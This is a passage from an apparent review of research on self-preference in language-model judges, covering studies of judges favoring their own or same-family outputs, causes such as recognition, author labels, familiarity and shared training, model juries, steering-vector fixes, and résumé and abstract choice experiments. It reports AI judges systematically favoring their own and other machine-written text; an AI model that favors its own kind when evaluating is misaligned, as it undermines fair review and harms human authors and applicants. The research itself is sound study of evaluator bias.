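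The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self bonuses, older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had a negative one, largely because it gave its own writing lower scores for faithfulness. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

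The human scores are noisy. The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the measure of quality is noisy, a regression corrects for too little of the real difference between models, and the rest ends up in the self bonus, raising it for strong models and lowering it for weak ones. This could produce part of the contrast between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. It is less likely to explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, also had a positive bonus. The results also stayed similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with averages from unrelated models. However, the regression doesn't separate favoritism from a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers.

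*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference alone, using judges that never saw their own answers. Judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI) compared answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pairing of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each family's answers won.

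| Answers by | From the same-family judge | From the other three judges | Family preference (points) | Same-family judge's support for other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 48.6% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 46.0% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 48.6% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 50.1% |

The last column, which looks at each judge separately, is misleading because it mixes self-preference with differences in answer quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group, and the Qwen judge gave them 62.0% support against 46.0% for the other families' answers, an apparent bias of 16 points. Yi's answers were the weakest, and the Yi judge gave them slightly less support than the other families' answers, so it appears unbiased. Comparing different judges on the same answers gives a self-preference of 7.6 points for both families. The average across the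 four families was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

Without the Qwen judge, this average falls to 3.7. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, which the researchers counted as ties. That removes the order effect but also hides any family preference in those pairs, so the true preference may be larger. To check whether same-family judges were just better at recognizing quality, the researchers added human verdicts on 248 pairs to their analysis, and the family effect didn't shrink. This check is limited because the two annotators whose labels were used agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they read. Familiarity may account for part of the preference, since text from a judge's own model family is easier for it to predict.

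### Results on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now old. Roytburg and colleagues tested models from GPT-3.5 to Llama 4 Scout, Awuni and colleagues used open models from 2024, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected their scores in November 2024. Several studies from 2026 test newer models, but none repeats the matched-control test on the strongest models of late 2026.

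*The Judge Is Not Impartial* used more recent models than the other studies. Its judges were GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, and two recent Qwen models. Each judge ranked all eight models' answers to 620 questions from practicing doctors, without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B. In simulated consultations with patients, the average difference was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

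The comparison slightly exaggerates the preference, because a judge that moves its own answer up also moves the other seven down, making the outside ranks worse than neutral judges would give. If all eight judges behaved alike, each would move its own answer up by about 1.07 places, not 1.22. A bigger limitation is that no human review has been completed, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answers higher because it favors them or because they have merits that the other judges miss.

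The same study shows why scores need to be corrected for each judge's leniency. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Both can happen if Terra grades all answers strictly. A conference that compared only the raw scores would conclude that Terra is biased against its own answers.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) made that correction by applying the *Play Favorites* regression to six recent models, with the average score from the other five judges in place of human scores. On a 10-point scale, the judges gave their own answers 0.38 extra points on average. Gemma 4 gave itself 0.82 extra points and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave itself none. Gemma's figure may be too low, because one of the other judges, DiffusionGemma, is a modified version of Gemma 4.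 If DiffusionGemma also overrates Gemma's answers, it raises the average used to measure their quality.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tests judges in several languages, uses both human labels and control judges. It measures how much more a judge favors a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. This removes the effect of tastes that models share but people don't. GPT-5 still favored GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6. These figures are close to the 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found in older open models, which suggests that preference for related models has not disappeared in newer models.

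Other studies found no clear preference, but they were less able to detect one. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's grades for models' use of software tools with the results of an automatic check. GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by 0.012 on average, within the range for the other four models (−0.024 to +0.034). But that average combines four measures, and on one of them GPT-5.4 overrated itself by 0.172. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference in GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that judged its own summaries. The judges disagreed with one another by 10 to 15 points on some models, so the study could have missed a smaller preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test with three judges, looked for lower failure rates among models from each judge's own family and found no strong pattern. This comparison, which also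 made the Yi judge look fair, can miss a preference for a family whose answers are worse.

### What a jury of models fixes

If each judge favors its own model family, an editor could reduce the bias by averaging the scores of several unrelated models. Suppose Gemini adds 1.5 points to papers written by Gemini. Averaging its scores with those of two unbiased models from other companies shrinks the bonus to 0.5 points. But if all three models add one point to any machine-written paper, the average still includes the whole point.

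*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a jury of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges marked answers to questions as right or wrong, and the researchers compared the resulting accuracy scores with those from human markers. On one set of questions, each judge was most generous to its own model. On another, the jury's errors varied less from model to model than any single judge's did, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

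The choice of jurors still matters. Awuni and colleagues found that a jury with one judge from the same model family as a candidate reached a different result from a balanced jury in 18.5% of comparisons. Excluding judges from the author's model family would prevent them from favoring the paper, but a paper by Gemini and a paper by Claude would then have different juries, and the one with stricter judges would score lower. An editor would have to correct for each judge's leniency before comparing the two papers.

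Juries are also less independent than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a jury is worth depends on how often its members make the same mistakes:

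effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2 votes. The jury was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, an editor without an answer key wouldn't know which judge was best.

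Choosing models from different companies helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated within families than between them, and a jury with the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes. Having the judges reason first, which may reduce a single judge's self-preference, made their errors more alike and lowered the jury's accuracy to 69.2%.

When all nine judges in Kohli's study agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. The study measured errors in classifying sentences, not favoritism toward an author, and some of the questions were ambiguous even to people. But agreement among judges also can't rule out a preference that they all share.

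## Experiments on what causes the preference

How to prevent a preference depends on what triggers it. If a judge scores a text higher because someone tells it who the author is, an editor can hide the author's identity, but that won't help if the judge responds to familiar phrasing. Researchers have tested four explanations.

| Explanation | Why the text would score higher | Test |
|---|---|---|
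| Recognition | The judge can tell that it wrote the text | Train the judge to recognize its own text and see whether its preference grows |
| Labels | Someone tells the judge that it wrote the text | Change the label but not the text |
| Familiarity | The judge finds the text easy to predict | Compare texts that are equally easy to predict |
| Shared training | The author model learned from the judge's writing | Train copies of one model on different judges' writing |

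The explanations also differ in which papers they predict the judge will favor. Recognition would help only the judge's own papers, while shared training would help papers by any model that learned from the judge. Familiarity could help any text that resembles what the judge would write, including text written by a human.

### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, ran the best-known test of self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human-written summaries. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In one prompt they asked which summary the model preferred, and in a separate prompt they asked which one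 it had written. They recorded the probability each model gave its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair, so 0.5 means no preference on the first prompt and no recognition on the second.

On XSum, GPT-4 scored 0.67 for recognition and 0.71 for preference. GPT-3.5 scored close to 0.5 on both, so its scores had room to rise. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on pairs of summaries with the correct answer to "which one did you write?" and tested it on different articles. As a control, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels.

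| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick (XSum) | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Its own summary, 2 examples | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Its own summary, 10 examples | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Its own summary, 500 examples | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The more readable summary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| The longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Preference rose with recognition, although the researchers had trained only recognition. The effect carried over to CNN/DailyMail, where the XSum-trained model's preference for its own summaries rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that recognition probably causes preference, but say their experiments don't fully establish it.

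The control rows suggest another explanation. A model trained to pick the longer summary gave its own summary almost the same probability when asked which one it wrote and when asked which one it preferred. It may have learned to pick the longer summary whatever the question. The copy trained to count vowels on CNN/DailyMail behaved the same way, scoring 0.18 for recognition and 0.17 for preference. If recognition training had a similar effect, GPT-3.5 learned to pick its own summary in response to any question about a pair, and the rise in preference is weak evidence about judges without that training. Panickssery and colleagues argue instead that because the control models fall on the same line as the others, the link between recognition and preference doesn't depend on what the model was trained to do.

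The experiment also had no outside measure of quality. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier self-preference studies with matched controls, the judges' uncertainty accounted for most of the measured preference.

Studies without fine-tuning also find that recognition and preference go together. Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which of two answers it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognizing it and preferring it were correlated at 0.63. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each piece of code. When a judge claimed its own code, it wrongly marked failed tests as passed 1.88 times as often as it did for unrelated models' code. When it didn't claim the code, the ratio was 0.72. On medical answers, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. But preference could instead cause recognition, if a judge claims an answer because it thinks the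 answer is good.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this, and also found that models generally fail to recognize their own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read the texts one at a time and picked the author from a list of the ten. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often linked good writing to those two families.

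In a second task, each model answered yes or no to whether it had written a text. A model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time, but the ten models averaged 82% on short texts and 72% on long ones. This comparison may understate their ability. A model that claimed 40% of its own texts and 20% of the others would be right only 76% of the time, despite having some ability to recognize its own writing. Some errors also came from the models' assumptions about themselves. GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning in one case that GPT-5 had not been released yet, and in another that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain.

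The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because a model can pick its own text out of a pair more easily than it can recognize that text alone. In Panickssery and colleagues' data, recognition dropped when a model saw a single summary, and GPT-4 denied writing almost every summary, including its own. A conference reviewer also reads one paper at a time. Longer texts did not help the models in *Know Thyself?*, so although a full paper contains more clues than a 500-word text, there is little reason to assume that an AI reviewer would spot its own paper unprompted.

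A model may also recognize its output without relying on style. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted a word into an answer by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which then called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the model's internal representation of that word to its earlier processing, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude was apparently checking the answer against its earlier internal state. Lindsey describes this ability as highly unreliable. It also would not help a model reviewing a paper in a new conversation, where the earlier state is gone.

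### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Telling a model that a text is its own may affect its judgment, even if it can't recognize its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by labeling each summary with its author's name. On XSum, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with the names swapped. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap lowered it only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either dataset. GPT-4 may have favored the summary labeled "GPT-4" because it associated that name with good work, not because it took the summary to be its own.

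Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by labeling work only as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". They tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model choose 20 story elements from 200 prewritten sentences, and repeat this 30 times. The ten models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence.

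For each judge, the researchers matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had given nearly the same scores without labels. They then showed the judge each selection under both an "own" label and an "other" label. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher under the "own" label. Comparing the labeled scores with the unlabeled ones shows whether the "own" label raised scores or the "other" label lowered them.

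| Judge | Labeled as its own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six of the ten judges, including Gemini and Kimi, raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as another model's. Claude and DeepSeek did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. Llama lowered scores under either label, but by less when the work was labeled as its own.

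Actual authorship made almost no difference in this test (0.02 points), which is expected because the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge already scored equally. The unlabeled scores are better evidence. Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average, but models whose selections they rated highly tended to do well with other judges too. After the researchers corrected for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, a preference of 0.18 points remained, which fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. The judges therefore reacted to believed authorship but not, as far as the test could detect, to actual authorship. The result may not extend to prose, because the models selected from prewritten sentences and so a judge had no wording of its own to recognize.

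Chae and colleagues repeated the label test with research proposals, which are closer to scientific papers. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them in a uniform style. Compared with the "other" label, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. These effects are small, though they would matter more in a ranking if the scores were bunched closely together.

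Submissions aren't normally labeled as the reviewer's own writing, but ICLR requires authors to describe their use of AI in the paper. If they name the model, an AI reviewer running on the same model could read that and react as the judges did. Chae and colleagues didn't test such disclosures, and they never labeled a text as human. Models can also be wrong about authorship, and in *Know Thyself?* GPT-4.1 named itself as the author of every text. If that belief raised its scores, it would raise them for all of them, which is leniency rather than self-preference.

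### Familiarity

A judge could also favor its own text without any notion of who wrote it. Language models write by choosing words they consider likely, so a model's own text tends to look likely when the model reads it back. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each word in turn. If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, each word was as uncertain as a random pick from four equally likely words. If each word had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10, and the text would be less familiar to the model.

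Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the verdicts of eight older models with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. They first measured self-preference as

bias = P(judge picks its own answer when people do) − P(judge picks the other answer when people do)

GPT-4 had the highest bias score. It agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the other one, for a bias of 0.52. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 still chose its own 57.5% of the time.

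Errors in the human votes could by themselves produce a bias score as high as GPT-4's 0.52. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons. That is about the rate we would see if its answer was really better in 95% of them and people picked the worse answer 8% of the time. In that case, more than half of GPT-4's apparent losses would be human mistakes, and a judge that always picked the better answer would get a bias score of about 0.62. Nobody knows the true error rate, so the 0.52 is weak evidence that GPT-4 favors itself.

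To test whether familiarity causes the preference, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity and checked how often each judge picked a given answer. Four of the six open models tested favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the low-perplexity answer was the judge's own or another model's. This would be expected if the preference came from familiarity, but not if it came from judges recognizing their own writing. The researchers couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they couldn't get its perplexities. They later found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also relied on perplexity more than people did, but the data contained no answers by those models.

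In newer work on family preference, Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. Answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. They then used a regression to predict a judge's support for an answer from whether the two came from the same family, controlling for quality, style and length. Coming from the same family raised the odds of support by about 35%, but by only about 12% once the regression also included the answer's advantage in predictability. The coefficient for same-family answers fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

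This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this type of regression, adding a variable can change a coefficient even if that variable isn't the cause. Clear writing may also be both easier to predict and better, in which case the judge would be right to prefer it. The remaining 12% was statistically significant.

Pombal and colleagues found a weaker role for familiarity in self-preference. They divided the answers each judge saw into four groups by perplexity and compared the judge's own answers with unrelated ones in the same group. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio of false passes between the two would be 1 within each group. In the most familiar group, it was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for following instructions, though the last wasn't clearly different from 1. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own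 answers to be informative. These results don't completely rule out familiarity, since a judge's own answers may still be the most familiar ones within the most familiar quarter.

In that study, the ratio for code also depended on length, rising from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 5.32 for the longest. Longer programs are harder to check, so part of what looks like favoritism may come from mistakes the judge can't find.

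Familiarity also can't explain the label experiment, where the scores changed and the texts did not.

### Shared training

Companies often train new models on text written by existing ones because it costs less than hiring people. A judge may then favor a model that learned from its writing, even if the two come from different companies. To test this, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. Copies of the same model, called students, differed only in which teacher they had learned from. The teachers then judged the students by comparing their answers to new questions.

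For each student, the leakage score compares the win rate from its own teacher with the average of its win rates from both teachers:

leakage = (own teacher's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

The researchers then average the leakage over the two students. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage is 10/50, or 20%. The result is the same for Gemini's student. The students' quality cancels out because both teachers judge the same answers.

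| Teachers compared | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

This is stronger causal evidence than the perplexity studies provide, because the researchers chose the training text. But the large scores all involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may write so similarly, and prefer such similar text, that neither strongly favored its own student, so the size of the effect depends on how much the two teachers differ.

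Li and colleagues also mixed human-written answers or answers from many models into the training data, and found that leakage grew with the share of the data that came from the judge. Leakage was largest for the smallest students, perhaps because small models learn a teacher's formatting more easily than its reasoning. The judges had difficulty recognizing their students' answers, so the preference doesn't seem to require recognition.

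A conference therefore can't guarantee an independent review by choosing a reviewer model from a different company. The model that wrote the paper might have been trained on the reviewer's outputs, and companies rarely disclose enough about their training data for the organizers to find out. Training may also cause search systems to favor machine-written text.

### Removing the suspected cause

If recognition or familiar style causes the preference, disguising the text should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model replace two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges recognized their answers less often and were less likely to prefer the wrong ones. The new words could have made the answers worse, so the researchers also showed the edited answers to judges that hadn't written them. Those judges changed their preferences much less, and in a check of 500 examples, human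 raters found the original and edited versions equally good. Rewriting code in a different style without changing what it did also reduced recognition and made judges more accurate about their own wrong answers.

These results show that part of the preference depends on wording. Either familiarity or recognition could explain them, because a synonym chosen by another model probably also makes the text less predictable to the judge.

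Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer in its own words. The judges recognized their own answers more often and preferred their own wrong answers more. If style were the whole cause, self-preference should have fallen further. The researchers think that, without differences in style, the judges relied on which answer they agreed with. But a paraphrase changes far more than two words, so it may also have made the rival's correct answer less convincing.

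To compare style with agreement, the researchers paired the judge's chosen answer with an explanation written by the rival, and the rival's answer with one written by the judge. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the rival's correct answer when it came with their own explanation, so for them style could outweigh agreement with the answer. The weaker models became more likely to choose their original wrong answer. An editor who has every submission rewritten in a neutral style might therefore reduce one source of bias without changing the judge's tendency to agree with its own errors.

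*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) changed the judge instead of the text. It recorded a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, for biased and unbiased verdicts. The average difference between the two sets is a steering vector, which researchers can add to the activations while the model judges. The paper also found such a vector by optimization. On XSum summaries, steering moved a self-preferring judge toward the verdicts of an unbiased one, whether or not the judge knew who had written each summary. This suggests that developers can reduce the preference, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the vector may capture anything that distinguishes biased verdicts from unbiased ones. Conferences also can't use the method with commercial models whose activations they can't access.

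### Which explanations the results support

The clearest causal evidence is for author labels, but they matter only when the judge receives information about the author. Experiments also directly support shared training as a cause. It may work through familiarity, since a model that learns from a judge's writing should produce text that the judge finds easier to predict. Shared training and familiarity together best explain why judges favor models from their own family, a preference that appeared even in judges that never saw their own answers. The evidence for self-recognition is weaker, because the fine-tuning result has a simpler explanation and models reading one text at a time mostly can't identify their own.

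None of these causes fully explains why judges choose their own wrong answers, because judges also favor content they agree with. Awuni and colleagues propose testing familiarity more directly by varying how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same. Until someone runs that test on scientific papers, the safest step for a conference is to remove author names and statements about AI use before a model reads the submission. This takes little effort and would prevent the label effect, but the writing would still be just as familiar to the model.

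## Choice and search experiments with human and machine text

The studies so far mostly compared models with other models, so they provide little evidence on whether models prefer machine text to human text. To test that, researchers have borrowed a design from economics. Economists detect hiring discrimination by sending employers identical applications under different names. If one name gets more interviews, the name must be the reason. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) kept the item the same and varied whether a person or a language model had described it.

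### Products, abstracts and films

The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each came with a human-written description, either the seller's text, the paper's abstract or a plot summary from Wikipedia. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote a competing description. The same models then chose between the human and machine versions without being told who had written either. They were prompted to pick which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to recommend buying.

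The human and machine versions matched in content more closely for some items than for others. For products, GPT-4 reduced the seller's text to a list of facts, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, the models received the full text without its abstract, with the abstract's original length as a target because they otherwise wrote two to three times as much. For films, they received only the title and year, so their summaries depended on what they had learned about the plot in training and could differ from the human versions in substance as well as style.

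Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also without knowing who or what had written each text. The table shows how often people and models picked the machine version.

| Machine text by | Item | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
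| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Paper abstracts | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The clearest result is for products, where people usually preferred the seller's text and models usually preferred the machine-written text. The gap between people and models is much smaller for abstracts and films, and there is no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

The models saw every pair in both orders. This controls for order effects but also pulls the results toward 50%, because a model that always picks the first text will choose the machine version half the time. Llama picked the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Order effects were milder for abstracts, where the models picked the first text between 40% and 58% of the time.

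*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the public data and found that in a typical run, the model's choice depended only on the order of the texts for about 40% of the items. If a model picks the machine text in 80% of the remaining cases, its reported rate is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68%. The table therefore probably understates how strongly the models preferred machine text when they responded to the content.

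The same five models served as writers and judges, so in the reanalysis Żatuchin could also compare how often a judge picked its own text over the human one with how often it picked another model's text over the human one. This comparison matters for the choice of remedy.

| Item | Picked own text | Picked another model's text | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 |
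| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The pooled difference is 1.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test had a 97% chance of detecting a self-preference of five points but would probably have missed one below three. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only related models, showed no extra preference for each other's text, but one pair is too little evidence to rule out the family preference of about seven points that Awuni and colleagues measured in other models. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a business interest in the result, but anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts.

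The models in this experiment therefore had a source bias, and they favored one another's writing about as much as their own. All five picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76% of the time. A conference that replaced one of these models with another would have kept most of the preference. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may differ.

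### Whether a small panel can say which abstract was better

The abstracts are the part of the experiment most relevant to science, and the hardest to interpret. Across all five writers, models picked the machine abstract about 61% of the time. Much of that preference comes from GPT-4's abstracts, which the models picked 78% of the time. They picked GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, which leaves an average of roughly 56% for the other three writers.

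People also liked GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 61% of the time. In *AI AI Bias*, an earlier version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) reported almost the same human figure (60%) and called the result for papers inconclusive, because GPT-4 might write better abstracts than scientists do. They also pointed out that an abstract, unlike a product description, is a sample of the thing being chosen, so a reader can reasonably take a clear abstract as a sign of a clear paper.

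In the published version, Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeds the human one. The models preferred GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time and the human assistants did so 61% of the time, which leaves a bias of 17 percentage points. The subtraction assumes that any real advantage in an abstract would also sway the human assistants, so their rate is the most that quality could explain.

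Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the models may be reacting to polished prose rather than machine authorship, and that some of the human texts may have been worse. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that scientists put a lot of effort into their abstracts, so the human abstracts were not amateur writing. They accepted that style could be the trigger, but argued that it would still be a mistake to treat the style of a description as evidence about the thing it describes, and that the harm to human authors would be the same. Both sides agreed that larger and more varied panels are needed.

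The size of the 17-point gap depends on how the assistants' undecided votes are counted. The assistants could say they had no preference, while the analysis left out the models' invalid answers. In the 2024 version, the assistants picked GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the scientist's 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The reported 60% is the share of all 279 choices, and it would be 65% without the undecided votes. If the published rates also include undecided votes, and these were about as common, leaving them out would shrink the gap from 17 to about 11 points for GPT-4's abstracts and from 11 to about 3 for GPT-3.5's. Order effects distort the comparison in the other direction because they hide part of the models' preference.

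A bigger problem is that the hundreds of choices came from only six people. Suppose the rate at which people pick machine abstracts has a standard deviation of 15 points between people. The average of six people then has a standard error of 15/√6, or about 6 points, and a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. That is nearly as large as the gap, and having the same six people read more abstracts wouldn't reduce it.

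Readers' preferences also depend on whether a model edited the text or wrote all of it. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers compared three versions of research abstracts. They preferred the model-edited version 45% of the time, and the versions written entirely by a human or entirely by a model 27–28% of the time each. If that holds generally, experimenters could conclude that people like machine text or that they are indifferent to it, depending on whether they tested edited or generated abstracts.

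A larger panel of the same kind would not settle which abstract was better either. An assistant from outside the field may not notice that a fluent abstract overstates the main result or omits a limitation. In that case, the assistants' preference for machine abstracts is partly a mistake, and subtracting it from the models' preference makes the models look less biased than they are. The models' choices may also reflect useful information that the assistants miss, which would make the models look more biased than they are. The experiment shows that the models' choices differed from those of a few assistants. To find out whose choices were better, a researcher would need experts who have read the papers.

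### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, ran a larger experiment and tried harder to control for quality. They took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were common, and had nine models each write a new version of the short summary at the top. They then showed each model its own summary and the human one, in random order, and asked it to pick the stronger candidate. They left out the rest of the résumé because it was the same for both.

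They define self-preference as the probability that the judge picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. A bias of 82% therefore means that the judge picked its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times. To control for quality, they used a regression that accounts for features such as length, tone, types of words and similarity to the rest of the résumé. If b is the coefficient for "the judge wrote this summary" in that regression, then

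bias = (e^b − 1) / (e^b + 1)

For GPT-4o, b was 2.305, which gives 9.02/11.02, or 82%.

Word counts and measures of tone don't capture how much a summary says about the applicant's record. The models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, while the human summaries often say little about that record. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant's own summary mentions an outgoing attitude and an ability to solve network problems. GPT-4o's version lists a degree, two languages, four past jobs and praise from customers. A screener who saw only these two summaries would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o's.

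Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the test, this time instructing each model to make the applicant's own summary clearer without adding or removing facts. The table shows the bias in both versions of the test, after the regression controls. The figures for revised summaries come from applying the formula to the published coefficients.

| Judge | New summary written from the résumé | Human summary revised |
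|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1% | −6% |

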